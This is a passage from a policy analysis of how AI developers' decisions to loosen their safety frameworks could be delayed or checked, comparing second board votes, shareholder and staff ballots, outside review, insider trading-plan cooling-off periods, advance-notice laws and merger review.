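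If Anthropic required a second vote after the Trust appointed a new director, the delay between votes would depend on when a seat fell vacant. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic said that this gave the Trust's directors a majority. Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned in May. The Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reviewed the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Under this rule, a loosening proposed in June would have waited at least four months, while one proposed in late March would have waited only a few weeks. If version 3.0 of the framework, which the board approved in February, had needed a second vote in late April, Narasimhan would have been one new voter among seven.

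The vacancy also weakened the Trust's control. As loops points out, it left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter at the time the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over a loosening, the chief executive, who is one of the two people who must propose any change to the framework, would have had the deciding vote.

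A better rule would require the Trust to confirm or replace all four of its directors between the two votes, after reviewing the proposed text, whether or not any seat was vacant. The Trust can already remove these directors. The rule would meet all three conditions for most of the board. Anthropic must already consult the Trust about changes to the framework, so the trustees would know about the proposed change.

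Anthropic could also give the Trust the second vote directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as already able to stop company decisions, but this power seems narrow. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the registration document denies the trustees any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. One exception is in the safety framework, which requires both the board and the Trust to approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model largely on the ground that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. It would be odd to require the Trust's consent for a report that relies on that argument but not for a permanent rule change that relies on it, as Version 3.0 did.

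The Trust warrants caution because it may lack AI safety expertise and because others may be able to override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who know little about the tests in a framework may defer to the people who wrote them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust, and Mowshowitz reads the October registration document as letting the founders overrule it if the employees join them. The trust agreement was not public when loops examined the structure, so outsiders could not check what limits it placed on the trustees.

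### Directors chosen by the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI has a similar structure on paper. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed all the directors of the company that develops the models, and it can remove them. But the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and when the restructuring took effect, the two boards had almost the same members. Only Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, was on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

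The two boards overlap so much that a second vote after the Foundation had reappointed the company's board would add very little. The directors would be reappointing themselves and then confirming their own decision. This substitute for an election would work better if most of the Foundation's directors had no seat on the company's board, or if only the directors without a seat took part in the second vote.

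A second vote that depends on the Foundation would also last only as long as the Foundation's power to appoint, and the structure may change again. A critic of the arrangement told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the state attorneys general, who had agreed to the restructuring, to modify its terms before the company goes public.

### A shareholder vote

Under Delaware law, shareholders vote by default on changes to a company's charter but not on changes to its safety framework. A company could hold an advisory vote on the framework at any time, but to make the vote binding it would have to write that into its charter or bylaws. The delay before the vote could be as short as the notice period for a special meeting or as long as the wait for the next annual meeting.

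Shareholders rarely reject what a board proposes. Since 2011, US law has required most listed companies to hold advisory votes on executive pay, and in a typical year only about 1% to 4% of large companies lose the vote. Investors and managers have opposing interests on pay, but they are more likely to agree about loosening a safety commitment when doing so brings a product to market sooner.

Management has an advantage in close votes too. Yair Listokin's *Management Always Wins the Close Ones* (2008) found that companies' own proposals passed narrowly far more often than they failed narrowly. If luck alone decided close votes, the two outcomes would be about equally common. Listokin concluded that managers can see how a vote is going and respond, for example by lobbying large investors who have not yet voted.

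A binding shareholder vote at Anthropic would be close to meaningless. Ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the filing, which Lichtenberg quotes. The exception is when a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share. Its votes then follow the split among the ordinary shares, some of which the founders also own. The special share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

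Anthropic's earlier investors gave up this influence themselves. In September 2026 the company asked shareholders to approve the founders' special share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, and it went public with the share in place. But the structure also denies a vote to some investors with a commercial interest in faster releases. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) lists Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock by Zinner's figures, among the holders with an economic stake but no vote.

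An advisory vote that left out the founders' shares would at least show the public what other investors thought. Delaware companies already count votes in a similar way when a controlling shareholder wants to buy out the rest. Such a vote would be more appropriate for a loosening that exposed the company to lawsuits than for one that put the public at risk, because investors bear the cost of lawsuits.

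### A staff ballot

Employees know more about their company's safety framework than any other group that might vote on it, and at Anthropic some of them see the unredacted risk reports. No US law gives employees a vote on company policy, so the company would have to create one. It could hold and complete the vote within weeks.

Anthropic already has a class of shares that lets employees other than the co-founders vote on "certain limited matters". If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need the employees to overrule the Trust, these shares help protect the Trust, which chooses most of the board. Anthropic could add any loosening of its safety commitments to the matters these shares cover.

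Staff have changed companies' decisions without a formal vote. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it removed that ban in February 2025.

OpenAI's staff used their power in the opposite direction. After the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Many of those employees were about to sell shares in a deal that depended on the company's survival. Staff who own stock have much the same interest in a launch as other shareholders, so a staff vote might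 approve weaker safety commitments by a large margin.

Management also decides who can vote, because it hires and dismisses the voters. After a year, a fast-growing company could have a substantially different electorate, and the people proposing the change would have recruited all of it. A secret ballot would protect dissenters from retaliation but would not solve this problem. Publishing the result separately for safety staff might help, since a loosening that most of them opposed would be hard to defend in public.

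### A second vote after an outside review

The remaining option is to let the same board vote again after an independent reviewer has published an opinion. Anthropic's framework already describes a review process that could serve as a model, though it covers risk reports, not changes to the framework. The company picks the reviewers, with the Trust's approval. They may have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on companies like it for their income. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they may write what they like as long as they protect confidential information.

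A review before the second vote fails as a substitute for an election because the same people would still decide. The directors would be better informed at the second vote, but they could ignore the review. Management could also steer the result by asking the reviewer a narrow question, such as whether the new text is clear rather than whether it is safer than the old one.

The timing of the review matters too. At present a reviewer receives a risk report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, so the directors may have made up their minds before the review appears. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing reviews first. For a loosening, the review would have to come out before the second vote, and preferably before the Trust decided whether to keep its directors.

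### Which substitute comes closest?

| Second decision | Are the deciders chosen afresh? | Do outsiders choose them? | Do those who choose know of the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board, after the annual election | Formally, but incumbents usually return | Hardly, where founders control the votes | Only if the company publishes it before voting starts |
| Anthropic's board, after the Trust confirms or replaces its directors | Yes, for four of seven seats | Yes, though trustees choose one another | Yes |
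| OpenAI's board, after the Foundation reappoints it | Formally | Hardly, if the two boards still overlap | Yes |
| Shareholders | No, but the electorate changes as shares change hands | Anyone can buy ordinary shares, but founders may outvote them | Does not apply, as shareholders decide directly |
| Staff | No, but the electorate changes with hiring | No, management hires them | Does not apply, as staff decide directly |
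| Same board, after an outside review | No | No | Does not apply, as nobody chooses new directors |

A review followed by the Trust's decision on its four directors would come closest to an election. Management could not be sure of keeping a majority for the second vote, and the trustees would have an independent opinion to read before deciding. This arrangement would still fall short of the Swedish model, because the public has no part in choosing the trustees and few ways to remove them.

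Most other developers have no equivalent of the Trust. At Meta or Google, the directors voting the second time would still owe their seats to the same controlling shareholders. These companies would gain more from publishing a proposed loosening early than from voting on it twice, unless they first gave someone independent of those shareholders the power to choose directors.

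## What does the cooling-off period for insiders' share-trading plans teach?

A delay can work even against someone willing to wait, if the information they hoped to exploit becomes public in the meantime. Since 2023, directors and officers of US companies who want the legal protection of a share-trading plan have had to wait at least 90 days after adopting it before trading under it. Sales soon after adoption have almost disappeared, and the remaining plan sales look less well timed. An AI developer that loosens a threshold after seeing its next model's test results has a similar advantage over the public, but publishing the results would not remove its reason to launch.

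### Trading plans and their misuse

US law forbids company insiders to trade shares on the basis of important information that the public does not have. This makes trading difficult for executives, who receive much of their pay in shares and often have such information. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 10b5-1 to help them. Under the rule, an insider who has no such information can write a plan that fixes the amount, price and date of future trades, or a formula for them. The insider then has a defence against a charge of insider trading, even if they learn important news before the trades go through.

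The original rule required no waiting period, so an insider could adopt a plan and trade under it the same day. An executive who knew in March that the quarter's results would disappoint could adopt a plan, sell before the announcement and cite the plan if challenged. The defence did not cover such a sale, because the executive already knew the bad news when adopting the plan. But the SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) acknowledges that outsiders find it difficult to establish what an insider knew on a particular day. Insiders could also adopt several plans and later cancel the ones that new information made unattractive.

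In *Gaming the System* (2021), Larcker, Lynch, Quinn, Tayan and Taylor studied sales under these plans from January 2016 to May 2020. They found that sales within 60 days of adopting a plan systematically avoided losses, as the share price fell considerably over the next six months. So did sales made in the same quarter the plan was adopted, before that quarter's results came out. Sales within 30 days of adoption were also about 50% larger than those made at least six months after it. *Gaming the System* recommended a wait of four to six months.

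The law firm Davis Polk did not think the problem was serious, pointing out that SEC enforcement had "never uncovered a wide pattern of such abuse". This is weak reassurance because the abuse is so hard to prove.

### What the SEC changed

The SEC adopted its amendments in December 2022, and the new waiting period took effect on 27 February 2023. Directors and officers may not start trading under a plan until the later of two dates:

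- 90 days after they adopt the plan;
- two business days after the company files its financial results for the quarter in which they adopted it.

The wait never exceeds 120 days. Other people who use a plan must wait 30 days, but companies buying back their own shares do not have to wait.

The SEC first proposed a flat 120-day wait for directors and officers. A quarter lasts about 90 days, and companies must report within 40 or 45 days of its end, so a 120-day wait would usually have ended after the next results came out. Many companies and law firms objected that this was too long. The final rule has a shorter minimum but ties the end of the wait to the filing of those results.

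The wait restarts if an insider changes the amount, price or timing of the trades, or a formula that affects them, as Proskauer explains. The SEC treats the change as the end of one plan and the adoption of another. Otherwise, an insider could adopt a harmless plan in January and rewrite it when bad news arrived in March. Even small changes count, according to Mondaq, but administrative ones, such as new account details, do not.

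Directors and officers must also certify that they have no important unpublished information and are adopting the plan in good faith. Everyone who uses a plan must keep acting in good faith while it runs. The SEC restricts overlapping plans and limits people to one single-trade plan in any 12-month period. Companies must disclose each quarter whether their directors and officers have adopted or ended plans.

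An insider can still trade outside a plan. An insider who skips the wait loses the defence, but the SEC would still have to prove insider trading.

### An example with dates

Suppose a company's chief financial officer learns in January 2026 that its largest customer is leaving. On Monday 2 February she adopts a plan to sell shares. She should not, and her certification is false, but nobody outside the company knows that. Ninety days later is Sunday 3 May. The company files its first-quarter results on Wednesday 6 May, and two business days after that is Friday 8 May. She must wait until the later of these dates, 8 May. By then investors have read about the lost customer and the share price has fallen. Under the old rule she could have sold on 2 February at the old price.

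Now suppose that on 1 April she lowers the minimum price at which her broker may sell. This counts as adopting a new plan in the second quarter. The 90-day wait ends on 30 June, but the company does not file its second-quarter results until 5 August, so without the 120-day cap she would have to wait until 7 August. With the cap, she can sell from 30 July, six days before the filing. If the company has not announced its main figures by then, she can sell before any bad news in them becomes public.

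The SEC set the wait to outlast the insider's private information, not mainly to give her time to reconsider. This partly answers the objection that a determined person will just wait. She can, but by 8 May the news about the customer is no longer worth anything to her.

### Did insiders stop timing their sales?

*Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) compares sales by directors and officers before and after April 2023, using a sample of 174,634 sales from 2021 to 2024, about half of them under plans. Among plan sales with a disclosed adoption date, the proportion made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. Larcker and his colleagues had found 58%, but they used a different form, on which insiders had to give the date. Many sales now occur 90 to 120 days after adoption, which suggests that insiders wait little longer than they have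 to.

Those figures show that insiders obeyed the rule, but not that the wait removed their advantage. To test that, Kim and colleagues measured how each company's shares performed against the market after a sale. If insiders are selling ahead of bad news, the shares should do badly soon afterwards. They did so before the amendment, but after it their performance was flat or slightly positive.

| Measure | Change for plan sales | Change for other insider sales |
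|---|---|---|
| Return relative to the market, 30 days after the sale | Up 1.9 percentage points | Up 0.8 points, weak evidence |
| Return relative to the market, 180 days after the sale | Up 6.3 points | No clear change |
| Chance that the sale preceded disappointing earnings | Down 3.4 points | No clear change |

The stock market could explain part of the improvement, because prices fell for much of 2022 and rose during most of the later period. But the market should have affected sales outside plans too, and those improved less. The results were also broadly similar when Kim and colleagues adjusted for the market in other ways.

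Critics had warned that a long wait would drive insiders to sell outside plans, where there is no wait. The plans' share of all insider sales fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.3%. It fell more among insiders who had previously sold within 90 days of adopting a plan. They made far fewer plan sales after the amendment, but about as many other sales as before, so most of the lost plan sales did not move outside plans. However, these insiders' sales outside plans did not become clearly less well timed, while other insiders' sales did. The rule seems to have reduced well-timed selling under plans without ending it elsewhere.

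Another gap is that insiders can still cancel a plan during or after the wait, and the company need not disclose this until its next quarterly or annual report. Kim and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise after insiders cancelled plans to sell, which suggests that some insiders expected good news. The researchers had no full record of cancellations from before the amendment, so they could not tell whether it had made them less common.

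Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, agree that insiders' behaviour changed but doubt that the wait alone changed it. The improvement was concentrated at companies where insiders had often sold soon after adopting a plan. This may be because the wait blocked those early sales, but these companies also had the most room to tighten their own controls, as law firms had been urging clients to do since 2020. The authorities added to the pressure by bringing civil and criminal cases against an executive, Terren Peizer, for adopting plans while he had important unpublished information. He was convicted in 2024.

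The waiting period is the most obvious explanation for why early sales nearly disappeared, since it targeted those sales. The better timing may be due more to company lawyers, who often check plans before insiders can adopt them. This makes the result harder to apply to AI developers, who might not strengthen their internal checks without a similar legal threat.

### What if the information stays private for longer?

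The SEC had not changed the waiting period by late November 2026, but the reporting schedule it depends on may soon change. In May, the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, and listed Rule 10b5-1 among the rules it would amend. For companies that switched, the wait would depend on the half-yearly report. The law firm SRFC expects that plans adopted in the first or third quarter would then reach the 120-day maximum more often.

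This could defeat the purpose of the wait. The chief financial officer who adopted her plan on 2 February would be free to sell on 2 June. The lost customer might still be a secret then, perhaps two months before the company published its half-year report in August.

Companies could avoid this by continuing to announce quarterly figures voluntarily. In Bloomberg Government's *Insider Trading Anxiety Muddles SEC’s Semiannual Reporting Push* (2026), one lawyer expected many to do so, and the SEC thought only about 20% of companies would switch to half-yearly reports. By 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 comment letters opposed the SEC's plan, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The plan was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised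 it.

A waiting period set in days works only if the assumption about how long the information will stay secret is right. Tying the end of the wait to publication is safer, as long as no maximum length lets the wait end sooner.

### A developer that has seen its own test results

An AI developer can be in much the same position as the chief financial officer. It sees a model's test results before the public does, and may not publish them until launch day. Suppose tests in April show that its next model crosses the biology threshold in the company's safety framework, but the safeguards required at that level are not ready. In May the developer redefines the threshold so that the model falls just below it, saying that the old wording was imprecise.

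Outsiders can judge whether the new wording is clearer, but they can't tell that it lets a particular model through. They had a similar problem when Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

A fixed notice period would not be enough. If the developer published the new threshold two months before the launch but withheld the test results until launch day, the wait would end before the public learned why the change mattered. Under the SEC's principle, a loosening would take effect at the end of a fixed notice period or some days after the developer had published the relevant test results for every pending launch that the change would affect, whichever came later. The developer could leave out details that would help someone build a weapon, but it would have to disclose which of the old thresholds each model had crossed or might have crossed.

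The certification would need more adjustment, because a company that always has models in training could rarely certify honestly that it knew nothing relevant. A named officer could instead certify that the company had published the test results bearing on the change. If that were false, an employee or regulator would have something more definite to challenge than the company's motives.

The developer might also prepare loosenings before it knew which one it needed. It could publish a mild change early and rewrite it when the test results arrived, unless rewriting restarted the wait. Or it could keep several alternative loosenings pending, then adopt the one that suited its model and withdraw the rest. The SEC restricted overlapping trading plans to prevent a similar tactic.

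### Where a launch differs from a share sale

Once the bad news is public, the chief financial officer can no longer profit from having known it first, but a developer can still make money from its model after everyone has read the test results. Publication prevents the developer from hiding why it wants the change, but the developer still has the same reason to want it. The wait therefore helps only if somebody uses the results to object and the developer has reason to listen, or if somebody has the power to block the change.

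A loosening is also more open-ended than a trading plan. The plan specifies particular trades or a formula for them, and an insider who changes those terms must wait again. A developer can use a loosened threshold for its current model and every later one, including models it has not yet tested. The public learns nothing about those untested models from today's published results.

Restarting the wait after a change creates a problem for a safety framework that it does not create for a share plan. Nobody comments on a draft share plan, but a developer would publish a proposed loosening partly to get suggestions for improving it. If even a small change restarted the wait, the developer would have a reason to ignore good suggestions. The rule could let a developer make its proposal stricter without restarting the wait, though people would sometimes disagree about which changes were stricter.

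The biggest difference between insiders' trading plans and AI safety commitments is enforcement. The SEC can sue insiders and prosecutors can seek prison sentences, whereas California could at most enforce a wait that a developer had chosen to write into its own framework. Insiders also get a valuable legal defence in return for waiting, while a developer that delays loosening its commitments gets no comparable protection.

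## Do advance-notice duties protect the people who are notified?

Advance notice mostly protects people who can use the time to leave, refuse or sue. It does little for people who are already committed, which is why US regulators decided to ban most interest-rate rises on existing credit-card debt instead of relying on 45 days' warning. If an AI developer announced a loosening in advance, its customers and staff could leave before it took effect, but the wider public, which would bear much of the risk, could not.

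### Five duties to warn

The rules in this section depend on people being able to act on the warning they receive, whereas the waiting period for share-trading plans works even if nobody outside the company does anything during it. In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) covers cuts to workplace pensions, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act covers mass layoffs, and the CARD Act of 2009 covers credit cards. The table adds the EU's rule on telecoms contracts and the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) approach to companies that change their privacy promises.

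| Change | Notice period | Who receives it | What they can do | Penalty for failing to warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower build-up of a pension (ERISA section 204(h)) | A "reasonable time", generally 45 days under Treasury rules | Affected members, their unions and contributing employers | Save more or change jobs, but not refuse | For egregious failures, members get the better of the old and new benefits; also a tax |
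| Mass layoff or plant closure (WARN Act) | 60 days | Workers or their union, the state and local government | Look for another job, but not refuse | Up to 60 days' back pay and benefits |
| Worse credit-card terms (CARD Act) | 45 days | Affected cardholders | Reject some changes, or stop using the card | Damages and action by regulators |
| New telecoms contract terms (EU) | One month | Customers | Leave without charge | Set by each country |
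| Looser use of personal data already collected (FTC practice) | None fixed | People whose data the company holds | Withhold consent, where an FTC order requires it | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |

### Layoff warnings that never came

The WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice before they close a plant or carry out a mass layoff affecting 50 or more. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 8,350 closures and mass layoffs from 2001 in *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003). Only 24% appeared to fall under the law, and employers gave notice in an estimated 36% of those. About two thirds of the notices gave the full 60 days, so workers got the required notice in roughly a quarter of the cases the law covered.

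The law's "one-third" rule exempts many layoffs. An employer that cuts between 50 and 499 jobs at a site has to give notice only if it is laying off at least a third of the site's workforce. A factory with 1,000 workers can therefore dismiss 300 without warning. In 2001 this rule excluded layoffs affecting about 415,000 people.

Employers can also try to stay below the threshold by laying people off in stages. To prevent this, the law adds together layoffs within 90 days unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. If a company with 150 workers dismisses 20 people three times in that period, it has to give notice. But lawyers told GAO that some employers spread their layoffs out to avoid the rule. An AI developer could similarly divide a large loosening into several changes, each too small to count as material.

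Three exceptions allow shorter notice. One covers natural disasters, and another covers business circumstances that the employer could not reasonably have foreseen. In 2005 a federal appeals court applied the second to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, because the firm could not have foreseen its criminal indictment 60 days before it dismissed staff. The third exception is for a "faltering company" that is seeking money or new business to avoid a closure, since news of the closure could scare investors away. An employer using any of these exceptions must still give as much notice as it can and briefly explain why the notice is late.

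No agency enforces the WARN Act, so workers have to sue in federal court. Most appeals courts that have ruled on the question count only working days when calculating back pay, which reduces the maximum from 60 days' wages to about 42. An employer that gives no warning may therefore owe little more than it would have paid its workers during the notice period. Some employers offer this money upfront instead of notice, and others ask workers to waive their rights, sometimes in return for severance pay. In GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1993), about half of the employers surveyed had given no notice. GAO suggested putting the Labor Department in charge of enforcement, but Congress has never done so.

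The law still had some effect, since GAO also found that employers were more likely to give 60 days' notice after it passed. Employers sent 5,349 notices in 2001, although only 1,974 closures and layoffs appeared to require one. Some evidently gave notice voluntarily or because they were unsure whether the law applied.

### Does notice help people who lose their jobs?

Workers who get notice can't refuse a layoff, but they can start looking for another job while they are still being paid. In the 1993 study, 47% of employers told GAO that notice had helped the workers they laid off, though employers are not the best judges of that.

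Better evidence comes from Sweden, where many workers become entitled to longer notice at 55. In *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency*, Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues compared people on either side of that age. Those with longer notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs, probably because they could search while still employed. American studies from around 1990 found mixed and mostly modest benefits.

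Employers worry that notice will make workers leave too soon or sabotage the business. GAO interviewed 23 employers that had given notice. Workers resigned early at 17 of them, but only two employers called this a hardship, and two experienced sabotage. The early resignations suggest that workers were using the notice period as Congress intended.

WARN notices also go to state officials, who can visit the workplace and explain what help is available before the workers leave. Workers who receive money instead of notice may be no worse off financially, but the state is less likely to reach them in time.

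### Pension cuts and a misleading notice

US employers may not cut pensions that workers have already earned, but they may reduce what workers will earn in future. Section 204(h) requires them to give notice of a significant reduction. According to the U.S. Code, an average plan member must be able to understand the notice and tell from it what the change will do. Until 2001 the law required only 15 days' notice. Employers may send the notice before formally adopting the change, but a material alteration in between in effect restarts the process.

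Members have no right to keep the old terms. If an employer lets them choose between the old and new formulas, the Treasury may simplify or waive the notice.

The penalty for failing to give notice is better designed than the WARN Act's because the employer can't just pay for the missing weeks. If it deliberately withholds the notice, or leaves most members without most of the required information, the members are entitled to the old benefits or the new ones, whichever are greater. The employer usually also owes a tax under the U.S. Code section *Failure of applicable plans reducing benefit accruals to satisfy notice requirements*.

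*CIGNA v. Amara* shows how long a remedy can take, even when workers have a right to sue. In 1998 the insurer CIGNA replaced its traditional pension with a new kind of plan. It told employees that the change would improve their benefits, but the change made many of them worse off in some respects and saved the company about $10 million a year. Employees sued in 2001 on behalf of about 25,000 people, and a trial judge found that CIGNA had misled its employees.

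The US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the judge had relied on the wrong part of ERISA to rewrite the plan, but that another part might allow similar relief. The judge then ordered CIGNA to pay employees the benefits they had earned under the old plan plus those they earned under the new one. An appeals court upheld that order in December 2014, almost 17 years after the change.

A misleading notice can be worse than none because it reassures people who might otherwise have objected. AI developers also write their own summaries of framework changes, and a rule that required notice without specifying its contents would permit omissions like the one in Anthropic's web log for version 2.1.

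### Why credit-card regulators gave up on notice alone

The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators examined the limits of notice in *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices* (Federal Register, 2009). Card issuers had been raising interest rates on money customers had already borrowed. By the industry's figures, issuers raised the rate on about 22% of accounts in a year, typically by eight percentage points. The industry argued that 45 days' notice would give customers time to pay off the debt or move it to another card.

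The regulators disagreed. They thought it unreasonable to expect people who had borrowed at one rate to repay everything at once because the rate had changed, and many would not find a comparable rate elsewhere. Customers also could not avoid the problem by choosing their card carefully, since a 2005 review of 28 popular cards had found only one that did not apply higher penalty rates to existing debt.

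The industry also proposed letting customers reject an increase by closing their account. Several states already required this, but few customers used the right. The regulators pointed out that almost nobody who understood the right would choose to pay more for money they had already borrowed. If customers used it, the effect would be much the same as banning the increases. It would cost the banks less than a ban only if many customers failed to read the notice or act on it, which was a poor reason to prefer it.

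The regulators therefore banned most rate increases on existing debt and most increases during an account's first year. After that year, they allowed higher rates on new purchases with 45 days' notice, because a customer could decide whether to keep using the card. They considered the same notice sufficient for future purchases but not for past ones. Although this is a regulatory judgement rather than an experiment, it does an unusually good job of separating the effect of notice from the effect of being able to leave.

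Congress put similar protections into the CARD Act before the regulators' rule took effect. Current federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, also let cardholders reject some other changes, such as higher annual fees. The issuer may then block new purchases, but it may not charge cardholders for refusing. The right to refuse does not cover interest rates or minimum payments, so the limit on increases is what protects existing debt.

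Research on the CARD Act also suggests that limits help borrowers more than information does, though it did not test the 45-day notice itself. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. It estimated that limits on fees reduced borrowing costs by 1.6% of average balances a year, and by more than 5.3% for people with weak credit scores. The law also required statements to show how much customers would save by paying off their debt in three years. The paper estimated that this raised the share of account holders making the suggested payment by only half a percentage point, from 5.7%.

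Limits can themselves harm consumers. In a model by Hong, Hunt and Serfes (2019), a ban on repricing existing debt leaves consumers worse off overall because it weakens lenders' competition for new customers, which is driven by the profit they expect to make from those customers later. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks had offset the fee limits with higher interest or less credit, but limits on fees and on repricing are different rules, so this finding does not settle whether repricing limits harm consumers.

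### Free exit and consent

*Contract duration and termination*, Article 105 of the EU's telecoms code, requires providers to give customers at least one month's notice of a contract change and to tell them that they may leave without further cost. Customers have at least a month after the notice to decide. France allows four months, under *Article L224-33 of the French Consumer Code*. A customer who leaves but keeps a subsidised phone may still have to pay for it.

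Customers have the right to leave unless a change only benefits them, is purely administrative and harmless, or is required by law. Providers therefore have less discretion than AI developers have under California's AI law, which lets developers decide whether a change is "material". But a right to leave does little to help customers if every rival makes the same change. The code also excludes messaging apps that do not connect to ordinary phone numbers, so WhatsApp users had no such right under it when the app changed its terms in 2021.

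Leaving may come too late to protect users' personal data, since the company already has it. The FTC warned in *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) that quietly changing terms of service could be unfair or deceptive. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) reports that the warning covered companies that start using customers' data to train AI and disclose this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment".

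The FTC had taken this position in 2004 against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The settlement barred Gateway from applying such changes to data it had already collected unless customers agreed. Gateway also had to give up the $4,608 it had made from renting the data. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek much larger penalties once a company breaks an order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for breaking one.

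Pension, credit-card and privacy rules thus all give stronger protection to what people have already earned, borrowed or handed over, and rely on notice mainly for what comes later. The closest equivalent for a safety framework would be to keep the old rules for any pending launch and apply a loosening only to models whose training had not yet begun. The developer could still change its policy for later models, but not for the one it was about to launch, where it had the strongest reason to loosen the rules.

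### Who would be notified when a safety framework loosens?

Business customers are best placed to act on a notice, but they may have little reason to. A bank that uses an AI model to answer customers' questions could switch to another provider, although it would have to test its product again. The loosening might not harm the bank, however, and might even get it a better model sooner. The new provider might also have weaker safety commitments than the old one.

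Staff have more reason to object and understand the change better. They can resign during the notice period, as some workers do when a layoff is coming, though they may give up valuable shares. A worker who finds a new job before a plant closes escapes much of the harm, but an AI researcher who resigns is still exposed, like everyone else, to whatever the company releases. The resignation helps only if it embarrasses the company or makes the model harder to build, and it leaves one fewer employee to oppose the next loosening.

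Most of the public has even fewer options. Someone who has never used an AI model could die in an epidemic that a terrorist started with its help. Cardholders can avoid higher rates on future purchases by cutting up their cards, but cancelling a subscription would not protect anyone from the epidemic. Non-users have no contract to leave and no right to reject the change, and under the state AI laws only an attorney general can sue for the penalties. An injured person might be able to bring an ordinary negligence claim, but only after the harm had occurred, and it would be difficult to prove that the loosening had caused it.

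Notice could still help some outsiders prepare, as it helps state officials before a layoff. If a developer planned to relax its limits on hacking, software companies could use two months to fix weaknesses and hospitals could update old systems. They would need to know roughly what the model could do, not just how the policy's wording had changed. Preparing for a new biological weapon would be much harder, because two months is rarely enough to develop a vaccine, let alone distribute it.

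A missed notice would also need a remedy that did not depend on individual losses. Under the WARN Act's approach, a developer that gave too little warning might pay a fixed sum for each missing day and still launch. The pension rule suggests a stronger remedy, which is to keep the old commitment in force until the developer gives proper notice. A launch that broke that commitment would then be a violation even if the developer had already rewritten its framework.

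Somebody would still have to enforce that commitment for people who could not protect themselves. Credit-card regulators did this for existing borrowers by banning most interest-rate increases on debt they already owed. A legislature could similarly forbid some loosenings of safety commitments, or let an authority review each one and block it before it took effect.

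## What changes when an authority can block the decision during the wait?

A company can't just wait out a delay if an authority may block its decision before the delay ends. US merger review works this way. When Congress exempted smaller deals from review, officials almost stopped investigating them, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. The closest arrangement in AI is much weaker. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice of certain changes to its corporate structure, but not of changes to its safety framework.

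### How US merger review works

Before 1976, American companies could complete a merger and leave the government to challenge it afterwards. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, rivals merged quietly and hoped their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time officials noticed. Even when the government proved a merger was illegal, courts often refused to undo it. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to report large deals and wait before completing them.

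The Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* describes the steps in merger review. The buyer and the seller usually both file with the FTC and the Justice Department, then must wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is offering cash directly to shareholders. Officials can end the wait early if they see no problem. If they want to know more, they can issue a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies may not complete the deal until 30 days after both have substantially complied. If the agency has taken no action by then, the deal can go ahead.

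A buyer can also withdraw its filing and refile it, which starts a new 30-day wait. This gives officials more time to resolve their doubts without issuing a second request, which can take companies months to answer. The buyer can do this once without paying a new fee, if it refiles within two business days and the deal has not materially changed.

Suppose two companies file on 2 March 2026, starting a wait that ends on 1 April. The agency still has questions, so the buyer withdraws on 30 March and refiles on 1 April, which moves the end of the wait to 1 May. On 30 April the agency issues a second request anyway. The companies finish answering it on 28 July, and the agency then has until 27 August to act. If the companies had taken until October to answer, the wait would have lasted until November.

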